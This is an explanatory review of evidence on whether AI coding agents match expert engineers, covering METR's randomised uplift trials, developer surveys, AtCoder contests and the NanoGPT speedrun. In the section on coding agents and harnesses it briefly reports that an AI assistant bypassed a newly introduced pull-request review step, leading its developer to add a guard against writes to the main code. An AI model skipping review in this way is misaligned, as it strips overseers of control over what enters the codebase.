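# Can AI match expert software engineers on hard projects? The evidence and the track record

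## What it means to match an expert engineer

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, checking and maintaining computer programs. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, were first used in it as a kind of autocomplete that proposed the next few lines as a programmer typed. By 2026 they write compilers, translate large codebases from one programming language into another and rebuild whole programs, sometimes with one engineer watching and sometimes with none. Whether that amounts to matching an expert depends on what is compared and how it is measured. The same project can look very successful when judged by how long it took, but much less so when judged by the work needed to maintain it.

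### The vocabulary

Source code is the text of a program as people write and read it, in a language such as C or Python. A processor cannot run that text directly, so for many languages a program called a compiler translates it into instructions the processor can execute. A codebase is all the source code of one project, and it may be millions of lines long.

Engineers check a codebase with a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that the program must pass. A single test usually runs one piece of the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Engineers run the suite again after each change, largely to catch regressions, which are things that worked before the change but fail after it. A passing suite is evidence that the program works, but not proof. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988)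 repeated an old warning that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Most teams don't let people edit the shared codebase directly. An engineer prepares a change separately and submits it as a pull request, which other engineers (in open-source projects, the maintainers) read, question, send back or accept. Accepting it merges the change into the code that everyone else builds on. An engineer may therefore write more code than colleagues merge.

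A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues over many steps. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of agents in open-source software, lists breaking a task into parts, debugging and connecting to other tools among the abilities that take agents well beyond autocomplete. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and restarts it. A harness can also include checks that the agent cannot skip, and *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a project that came to need them. Weber built an exam-grading application with an AI assistant that wrote all the code. On the fifth day she began sending changes through pull requests, and the assistant bypassed that step the same day. On the sixth she added a guard that stopped the assistant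 from writing to the main copy of the code. Credit for what an agent achieves therefore belongs to the model and the harness together, and partly to whoever wrote the tests.

### Why a large project is not a long exercise

A coding exercise has a clear statement, a short solution and an automatic check that takes seconds, and usually nobody looks at the code again. A large project has many interacting parts. Brooks's 1980s essay *No Silver Bullet* points out that a bigger program contains more *different* elements rather than more copies of the same ones, so complexity grows much faster than size. The requirements are also often unclear, even to the people who want the software. One feature of Weber's application, a report for students, met its written specification and passed its tests but was still wrong. The specification called for checkboxes against each grading criterion, and it became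 clear only in use that the real need was readable feedback. Somebody also has to maintain the software for years. Google's engineers, in their book on software engineering, call it "programming integrated over time" and estimate that sensible answers to how long code should last vary by a factor of about 100,000. They give the example of a hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly, which lists its entries in no guaranteed order. Code that relies on the order may work today and break years later, when someone updates the underlying library.

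Brooks concluded that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing it, not writing the code. If he is right, writing code faster speeds up only the easier part. AI agents also run tests and propose designs, so for any large AI-written program it matters how much of the specification, design and testing the agents did and how much people had already done.

### Three comparisons

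People offer at least three comparisons as evidence about AI and expert engineers, and each answers a different question.

Comparing an expert's work with and without AI measures how the tool affects that expert's work. The expert picks the approach, throws out bad output and decides when the work is finished, so a good result doesn't show that the AI could have managed alone, and a bad one may be due as much to the expert's habits as to the AI. The control group also needs careful design. Wilson (2026), in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, notes that developers without an AI assistant still have documentation, colleagues and time to think, so a control group with none of these resembles no real workplace.

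A different comparison gives an AI working alone and an expert the same task and the same scoring. Programming contests work this way. The same idea underlies time horizons, which measure the length of task, in expert working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, explains in its notes on a 2025 talk that the people work without AI and the agents work without help, so the results do not describe how fast a person and an agent work together. An AI can make experts faster even if it does worse than they do in this comparison. Doing better than them can still change little at a company where few tasks are so clearly defined.

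Claims about replacing expert labour require a different comparison, between an AI-led project and the team that would otherwise have done the work. In an AI-led project, agents write nearly all the code, while people set goals, build checks and supervise. This comparison is the hardest to make because hardly anybody builds the same large program both ways. Sometimes no team would have done the work at all. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it cheap. Without AI, nobody would have built such a program, so the months of labour it "saved" are months that no employer would have paid for.

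### Yardsticks

Working hours measure the labour people put in, while calendar time measures how long a project takes from start to finish. The two are loosely related for human teams. Agents weaken that relationship, because a run that lasts a whole weekend may take half an hour of an engineer's attention.

The cost of a project done with AI has to include both the model and the people who work with it. The usual figure is the API cost, the price of the model's work at its developer's public rates. This is easy to quote because it arrives as a bill, while the salaries of the people who wrote the instructions and checked the output are easier to forget. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software work with agents, criticises earlier productivity research for counting the human effort saved but leaving out API fees, prompt writing, checking and long-term maintenance of the code.

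A program is correct if it does what it should, and maintainable if engineers can keep changing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of AI use inside the company that develops the Claude models, defines good code by the same two qualities. The code must work, and another engineer must be able to understand it and build on it. A test suite partly measures correctness within minutes. There is no comparable test for maintainability, which becomes apparent slowly as people try to add to the code.

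The other measures are proxies for value to users, which can differ sharply from speed. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about the two separately, and gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the gain in speed is large, but the gain in value is small because the project hardly needed the dashboard.

Nearly every announcement reports lines of code, because anyone can count them. Wilson objects that an engineer who replaces 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones has improved the program, yet the change counts as a loss by this measure. Decades earlier, Dijkstra had said that people who count lines should treat them as "lines spent" and not as "lines produced", since someone has to read, fix and maintain every line. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, adds that an AI may use more lines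 than a person would for the same function, and that AI makes code so easy to produce that people are tempted to write programs that are barely useful. Anthropic acknowledges that its own count of merged lines almost certainly overstates the true gain.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, argues that a line count does carry information because human output has a hard limit. He puts an ordinary day for one engineer at 50 or 60 lines of debugged, production-ready code, and an exceptional day at 200. A thousand such lines a day would be a real improvement, he says, provided the quality is the same. Once someone has established that the code is equally well tested and equally easy to maintain, the line count is a fair index of output. Until then, it mostly measures how much text was produced.

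Counting pull requests or closed tickets (items on a team's to-do list) is also unreliable, because people who know they are being counted split their work into smaller pieces. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, holds that nobody can measure software productivity at all, so every metric is weak evidence at best. That seems about right for the output of a whole company, but it may be too pessimistic for a single well-defined task, where hours and test results are meaningful.

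### Measured baselines and estimates

A human baseline is the time or score that skilled people achieved on the same task, while an estimate is someone's opinion of what they would have achieved. Both are often described in the same way ("work that would take an engineer three months"), so readers have to check which one is meant.

The quality of a measured baseline depends on the people who set it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists details that are also worth reporting in software: the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, their working conditions, and how their test differed from the AI's. Where no baseline exists, the evaluation report should explain why and describe how the evaluators obtained any expert judgement they used instead. For software, it would also help to report whether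 the engineers already knew the codebase.

Estimates of how long a person would need for the same work often come from the engineer in charge. Anthropic describes a batch of more than 800 bug fixes by Claude that the engineer overseeing the work judged would have taken a person four years, though nobody tested this by having a person do the work. Other estimates come from a model. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Claude used the record of each conversation to estimate how much time AI had saved on the task. Anthropic lists the method's main weakness, which is that the record leaves out the time people spend elsewhere, for instance on checking Claude's work.

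The history of an existing program offers a third kind of figure. If a tool took its makers ten years and agents copy it in a week, the ten years include working out what the tool should do, which the agents could skip. Measured baselines are expensive, and METR notes that trials which require people to work without AI may become more so as AI improves, because the extra effort of going without it grows. So the human times for the longest and most impressive projects are the most likely to be estimates.

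### The speed-up factor, and what happens to the rest of the job

The speed-up factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A task that takes six hours without AI and four hours with it has a factor of 1.5. A value below 1 means that AI slowed the work. Percentages often cause confusion, so it helps to convert them. A task that takes 20% less time with AI has a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one that takes 20% more time has a factor of 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

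A factor for one task is not a factor for a whole job. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. Count the whole job as one unit of time. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, the accelerated part shrinks from p to p/s, and the speed-up of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Suppose engineers spend 40 hours of a 100-hour job writing code and 60 on design, review, testing and finding out what users want. If agents write the code ten times faster, then p = 0.4 and s = 10. The coding takes 4 hours and the other work still takes 60, so the job takes 64 hours and the overall speedup is S = 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

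If the agents wrote the code instantly, the job would still take 60 hours, and S would reach only 1.67. Speeding up coding to s = 10 already achieves nearly all of that gain, so any large further gain has to come from review, design and testing. If AI also halved those 60 hours, the job would take 34 hours and S would be about 2.9. But the 60 hours can also grow, because agents tend to produce more code for someone to review. In this example, 36 extra hours of review would wipe out the gain at s = 10. Anthropic says it has met a version of this problem, with human code review as the new bottleneck. Weber and her colleagues found that evaluation limited their progress even though Weber was the developer, user and subject expert, which makes checking about as easy as it ever gets.

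The share matters more than the speed, as a few values of S make plain:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Brooks used the same arithmetic to question the programming methods promoted in the 1980s. He wrote that a new method could bring a tenfold gain only if the labour it removed made up nine-tenths of the work, and he doubted that it did. An AI-led project is in effect an attempt to push p towards 1 by having agents test and review code as well as write it.

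The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks and work of equal quality, but real engineers rearrange their days. Kwa derives the same ceiling, 1/(1 − p), for the case where code and other work are strict complements, like left and right shoes. Where extra code can partly replace other work, such as a quick prototype in place of a long design discussion, people move their hours towards coding and can exceed the ceiling. In a small example from METR, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the same tasks take six hours. That is a speedup of 1.33, which matches the formula for p = 0.5 and s = 2. The engineer then fills the day with four more pull requests. The new list would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speedup on that list is 1.5.

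The gain in value lies between the speedups on the old and new task lists, as long as the engineer divides the time sensibly and knows how much AI helps with each task. The gap between the two speedups widens as AI gets better. In METR's more extreme case, where pull requests become five times faster, the speedup is 1.67 on the old list and 3 on the new one, and the gain in value is 2.24. An experiment that fixes its tasks before anyone thinks about AI will measure a speedup near the low figure. An engineer who looks back over a month of agent-built work and estimates how long it would have taken by hand will get the high one.

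## Randomised trials with experienced developers

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who or what gets a treatment, so a consistent difference in the outcome probably comes from the treatment. METR ran such a trial on AI coding tools between February and June 2025, and it remains the best-known attempt to time expert programmers with and without AI. The developers' work took 19% longer when they could use AI, which surprised METR and most outsiders.

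The tools in that trial were several generations behind those of late 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to how much AI helps an expert today. The design still deserves close attention, because METR's later attempts had problems with parts of it that had worked the first time, and because the trial showed that experts misjudged their own speed.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The average project was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR, which ran the study, paid the developers $150 an hour.

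Each developer first listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features. Items were supposed to take no more than two hours, so developers split up longer ones. They forecast how long each item would take with AI and without it. METR then tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that item. If AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

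The developers then worked much as usual. They submitted a pull request, another developer typically reviewed it, and they made any changes the reviewer asked for. They logged their own hours before and after review, and usually recorded their screens.

Because the tasks were listed before they were randomly assigned, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one change into several, a persistent problem in studies that count output inside firms. The projects also reviewed the work themselves, which kept its standard roughly the same with and without AI.

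The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks took 34% longer on average, but they were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. METR adjusted for this with a regression on the logarithms of the times, using each forecast as a measure of difficulty. This reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The data are therefore consistent with a slowdown anywhere from trivial to large, but not, by the usual statistical standard, with a speed-up.

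Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked outsiders to predict the result, and their forecasts were further off. The 34 economists expected a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts expected a cut of 38%.

The developers estimated task length reasonably well, but they expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. The correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6 (1 would be perfect), both with and without AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the gap between forecast and result at 43 percentage points and says tasks took about 56% longer than developers expected. The 56% is roughly 119 divided by 76, which are the actual and forecast times with AI as percentages of the time without it. It therefore holds only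 if the developers' forecasts for work without AI were right.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR's researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. In the 74 recordings they kept for analysis, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reading its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Prompting, waiting and reading output took more time than AI saved on typing and searching.

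METR assessed 20 possible causes of the slowdown. It found evidence that five contributed, unclear or mixed evidence on nine, and evidence against six. METR warned that the trial was too small to prove any single cause.

The evidence best supports five explanations for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and old, and developers reported that AI performed badly in them. AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge of how things are done in a project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The fifth explanation is over-optimism, since people who expect AI to help will keep using it where it doesn't.

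It is unclear whether three factors contributed to the slowdown. Some developers said they used AI more than they normally would because they were in an experiment, but those who didn't report this slowed down about as much. Developers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks with AI, so they may have taken on more than they had planned. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier.

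Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and a common objection is that they were beginners with the tools. METR found a similar slowdown among those who had used it, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, which is evidence against the objection but doesn't rule it out. METR also found little cheating (three cases in 54 recordings), and got similar slowdowns when it measured and estimated the effect in other ways.

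One of the 16 developers has described his month in the trial. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He did 19 tasks on it, nine with AI allowed. When he asked the agent to write many similar tests, it did not follow conventions visible in neighbouring files, so he kept correcting it and rewriting his prompt. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then make a bizarre mistake, and he would start again. The models were also poor at turning web standards into code, apparently because they relied on outdated versions of them. One kept trying to add a constant that was not in the standard.

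He had little experience with agents but doubts that this explains much, because agent mode is not hard to learn. He found some of the repetitive work more fun with AI because he could make a game of getting the agent to do everything, though he doesn't think it was faster. One task he had estimated would take 30 minutes took over four hours with AI. He doesn't read much into that, since he misjudged tasks both with and without AI.

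By his account, the screen recording kept him from drifting off to other things, so on the tasks without AI he sat down and wrote code he understood. This might have affected the result, because concentrating may have made his unaided work faster than on an ordinary day but could not shorten the wait for a model.

How the developers used AI also matters. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent had limited abilities and that developers used it interactively instead of handing over a task and coming back later. The jsdom maintainer expected more from running several agents in parallel, which the trial was not designed to measure. METR had early evidence that agents running alone on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often build the core of a task from these projects. However, they usually left out documentation, tests or the required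 formatting, which leaves an expert with much still to do in a project with strict reviewers.

### How far one trial reaches

The interval from 2% to 39% accounts for chance variation within the trial, but not for the possibility that other developers, projects or tools would have given a different result. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tries to include this second source of uncertainty. It treats the measured effect as the sum of the average effect across all settings, the difference between the effect in METR's setting and that average, and sampling error.

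A single trial can't show how much results vary between settings. The reanalysis therefore estimates that variation from large collections of medical and economic trials in which several teams tested the same treatment. Depending on the collection and the assumptions, the estimated probability that AI slowed developers *on average across settings* is between 66% and 79%. In one version, a repeat of the trial elsewhere could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 2.8 times as long to tasks going 2.4 times as fast.

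For the setting that METR studied, though, the estimate shrinks by only a point or two. Medical trials are also only a rough guide to how much coding trials vary, and the reanalysis itself suggests that the real spread is wider. The trial is best read as good evidence about experts working in codebases they knew well in early 2025, and weak evidence about programmers in general. METR said much the same at the time, and thought AI might well bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

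In one experiment, developers hired through the freelance site Upwork wrote a very basic web server, with the tests visible to them. Those given GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished 56% faster than those without it, and less experienced developers gained more. Becker and colleagues note that this small, standard task is unlike most of what developers do for a living and probably similar to a lot of the text that models train on.

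*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, in which a random subset of developers received a code-completion assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks (standard error about 10 points), and again the less experienced gained more. The trials counted completed tasks, so the 26% is not a speed-up factor in METR's sense.

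None of these trials followed the code after it was finished. Borg (2025) did, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned some of the resulting code and changed it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for one feature in one application, but the experiment did not test what happens after years of changes to a project of a million lines.

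### The follow-up, and the people who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, with a warning not to trust them. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The method was the same, but the pay had dropped to $50 an hour.

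Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The table converts these figures and those from the first trial into speed-up factors.

| Group | Change in task time | Speed-up factor | Interval for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 | |
| Early 2025, developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 | |
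| Early 2025, measured | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR's explanations for the 2025 slowdown suggest that they should have gained more from AI than developers with long experience in huge codebases, yet their estimated gain is lower. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance, or it could reflect which developers were missing from the data.

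The main problem was selection bias. A trial of this kind decides at random whether developers may use AI on each task, so they must do about half of their work without it. By late 2025, more and more developers refused these terms. They were the ones who expected the most from AI, so METR thinks their absence lowers the measured speed-up.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Suppose such a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each, with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a 2.8-fold speed-up. If the developer submits only the first eight, METR records 16 hours either way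 and no speed-up.

The lower pay probably made both problems worse, because a developer who dislikes working without AI gives up less money by staying away. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because the ten developers who returned had lower pay as well as better tools.

Some developers agreed to random assignment but then did not finish all their no-AI tasks, and one finished none. If developers drop the most tedious tasks, the remaining no-AI tasks are the quick ones, and AI again looks less useful than it is.

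Time was also hard to record, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. Counting the whole wait toward the first task makes AI look too slow, and counting only the minutes spent on prompts makes it look too fast because it leaves out the time lost switching between tasks. METR calls the recorded times of developers who run several agents unreliable, and the error could go either way. Differences in quality could also bias the results in either direction, since some developers said they wrote more tests or documentation, or code of a different standard, depending on whether they had AI.

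METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect, and says that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The argument for a lower bound is reasonable, but it assumes that the developers who stayed away because they expected a large gain from AI would have had one. The first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. If these developers were the most optimistic but not the ones AI would have sped up most, their absence biases the result less than it seems to.

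Lost practice creates a bias in the opposite direction. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that engineers who now depend on language models work more slowly without them than engineers did before the models existed. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The post gives a hypothetical task that took eight hours without AI in 2024 and takes 20 today. If it takes four hours with AI, the speed-up is fivefold relative to today's engineer but only twofold relative to the engineer of 2024. A company deciding whether to cancel its AI subscriptions should use the first figure, while a claim that AI has multiplied what expert engineers can do should be based on the second.

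METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It bases this belief partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that the first trial gave reason to doubt.

### Felt speed and measured speed

People increasingly won't work without AI, so one alternative to a trial is to ask them how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI as without it. When asked about the *value* of their work, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question.

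METR had expected such a gap, as in its example of the quickly built dashboard. The value questions estimated the same quantity in different ways. One asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The answers agreed only moderately, even for two questions that METR had designed to be near mirror images.

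Looking back, respondents also put the gain in value from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025, midway through METR's first trial. Developers in that trial believed AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, which means it slowed them down. These results don't contradict each other, because the survey covered different people doing other kinds of work and asked about value rather than time. But the respondents remembered early-2025 AI about as favourably as the trial's developers did.

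METR gives several reasons to doubt its survey results. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and much of the rest of the sample came from its own staff and their professional networks. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowledge of the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured.

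It is hard to say how much to discount self-reported gains. METR knows of only one study that measured felt and actual gains for the same people on the same quantity, its own trial of 16 developers. Subtracting that trial's 40-point gap between the two from every later survey would be a mistake, because the tools, the work and people's experience have all changed. But the trial still shows that people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

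The survey also found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep AI tools, based on METR's rough estimates of pay. METR treats this as weak evidence. People may want to keep a tool because it makes the day less tiring, as some developers said in 2025, which is a benefit even when the work takes just as long.

### A fixed task and two models

After the second trial, METR listed ways around the selection problem. It could pay more for short, intensive experiments, or randomise people instead of tasks, though AI enthusiasts would then be more likely to refuse to take part. It could also study records of everyday use, and it has examined 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the gain from AI. Or it could give everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back work they would hate to do without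 AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a research note from the end of November 2026, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model). They were randomly assigned to work with Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

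A task like this suits the method because the script's running time measures progress. Anyone can check it at any time, and nobody has to decide when the work is finished. But the result covers only one piece of machine-learning engineering, with a clear goal and a quick test, and most work on a large codebase has neither.

More importantly, no group worked without AI. The 1.8 is how much faster people were with one model than with another, so it doesn't show how either compares with an unaided expert. Multiplying it by a speed-up from the earlier trials, for example 1.22 × 1.8 = 2.2, would be wrong because the 1.22 comes from other people, other tasks and a mixture of tools. The calculation is valid only if someone measures both factors on the same task.

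An earlier study also compared AI tools only with each other, and nobody in it worked without them. According to RDEL's newsletter article *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI gave 20 experienced Copilot users realistic tasks to do with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot.

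Dropping the no-AI group solves the recruitment problem, since everyone gets to use AI, and lets METR track progress from one model to the next. To restore a comparison with unaided experts, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, also on LessWrong, proposes estimating how long a fixed set of tasks would take a person without AI, then timing people who use the latest agent, so only the time with AI would be measured. One example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code, which the post estimates would have taken an engineer 80 hours in 2022. It estimates that a study of 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times that for specialist fields.

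## Programming contests and speed records against human experts

Contests avoid the recruitment problem that spoiled METR's second trial. Entrants have agreed to work without AI and have a strong incentive to work fast. Everyone gets the same problem and the same scoring, so contests provide a measured human baseline.

### The AtCoder finals

In July 2025, twelve people and an OpenAI system spent ten hours on a single problem in the heuristic division of the World Tour Finals, an annual programming contest held in Tokyo by the Japanese company AtCoder. OpenAI sponsored the event. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, won. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for him and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a margin of about 9.5%. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder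 Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran on its own throughout and that Dębiak overtook it only at the last moment.

A heuristic contest sets a problem with far too many possible answers to check, so finding the perfect one is out of reach. Competitors write programs that look for good answers, and better answers earn more points. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), competitors could submit a program every five minutes and watch a provisional ranking. AtCoder decided the final ranking on held-out inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs behind the provisional ranking was risky. The size of the scores depends on the problem, and a 9.5% margin can't be converted into hours of work.

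The Tokyo AI company Sakana AI has entered its agent, ALE-Agent, in AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. The agent placed 21st among 1,000 people in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That December it came first in a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. The problem involved machines that produce apples and machines that build those machines, and the program had to decide which to upgrade and in what order.

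The problem setters expected competitors to sketch many overall plans quickly, then refine the promising ones with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a plan, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. ALE-Agent also used annealing, but it let the search rebuild large parts of a plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had thought it would be hard for language models. He was stunned by the result, though he still judged people better at the part that needed insight from experiments. He attributed the agent's advantage to the overwhelming number of things it tried.

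The agent made 4,773 calls to two language models, and the winning entry cost about $1,300 in total. Four hours of one expert's time would cost less than half that, $600, at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial. The agent also did not win consistently: Sakana AI calculated that the agent's results over all its contests corresponded to 66th place among active users.

OpenAI's system won the July 2026 finals easily, reversing the earlier human lead. AtCoder had stretched the heuristic contest over two days, chosen a problem meant to favour people, and offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that Dębiak guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

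The next day OpenAI entered the algorithm division, where programs must compute exact answers to mathematically difficult problems. Its models had not been good enough to compete there a year earlier. The system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. There were two problems that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system had no internet access and needed about three hours for one of the two hardest problems. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system had typically finished earlier contests in under an hour.

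### The NanoGPT record

Programming contests last hours or days, but the NanoGPT speedrun has been running since May 2024, and anyone can enter. Contributors compete to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training must bring the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, down to 3.28. Each record is a public change to shared code, and the next contributor starts from it.

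People made most of the progress on the NanoGPT speedrun. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports that the record time fell from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then dropped to 2.33 minutes. By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast as the original.

In April, METR (2026) published a classification of the first 77 records, which one of its researchers made with the help of Claude Code. The researcher graded how obvious each idea was (shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough) and noted whether contributors had imported it from elsewhere, adapted it or invented it. The total speed-up is the product of a factor of 6.7 from imported ideas, 3.0 from adapted ones and 1.6 from invented ones. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model during training that makers of much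 larger models later adopted. Inventions made up 33% of the later records.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always together with a person. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate, and none of the ideas was invented. One of the agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records picked at random look much the same. It also doesn't know how much people steered the agents or how many attempts failed.

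METR then ran agents itself and compared their costs with people's. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement; with larger budgets, people achieve more. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% cut in training time, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. It started six models from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days.

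GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived re-testing. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5% and 1%, roughly what one or two human records achieve. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, but these depend heavily on what a person's 1% is assumed to cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
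| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, which METR (2026) attributes partly to its own harness. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. Both spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said the bottleneck was ideas.

Newer models have done better on a related record, which counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contributors change little beyond the optimizer and its settings. In spring 2026, the company Prime Intellect had agents work on it for two weeks. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that after about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

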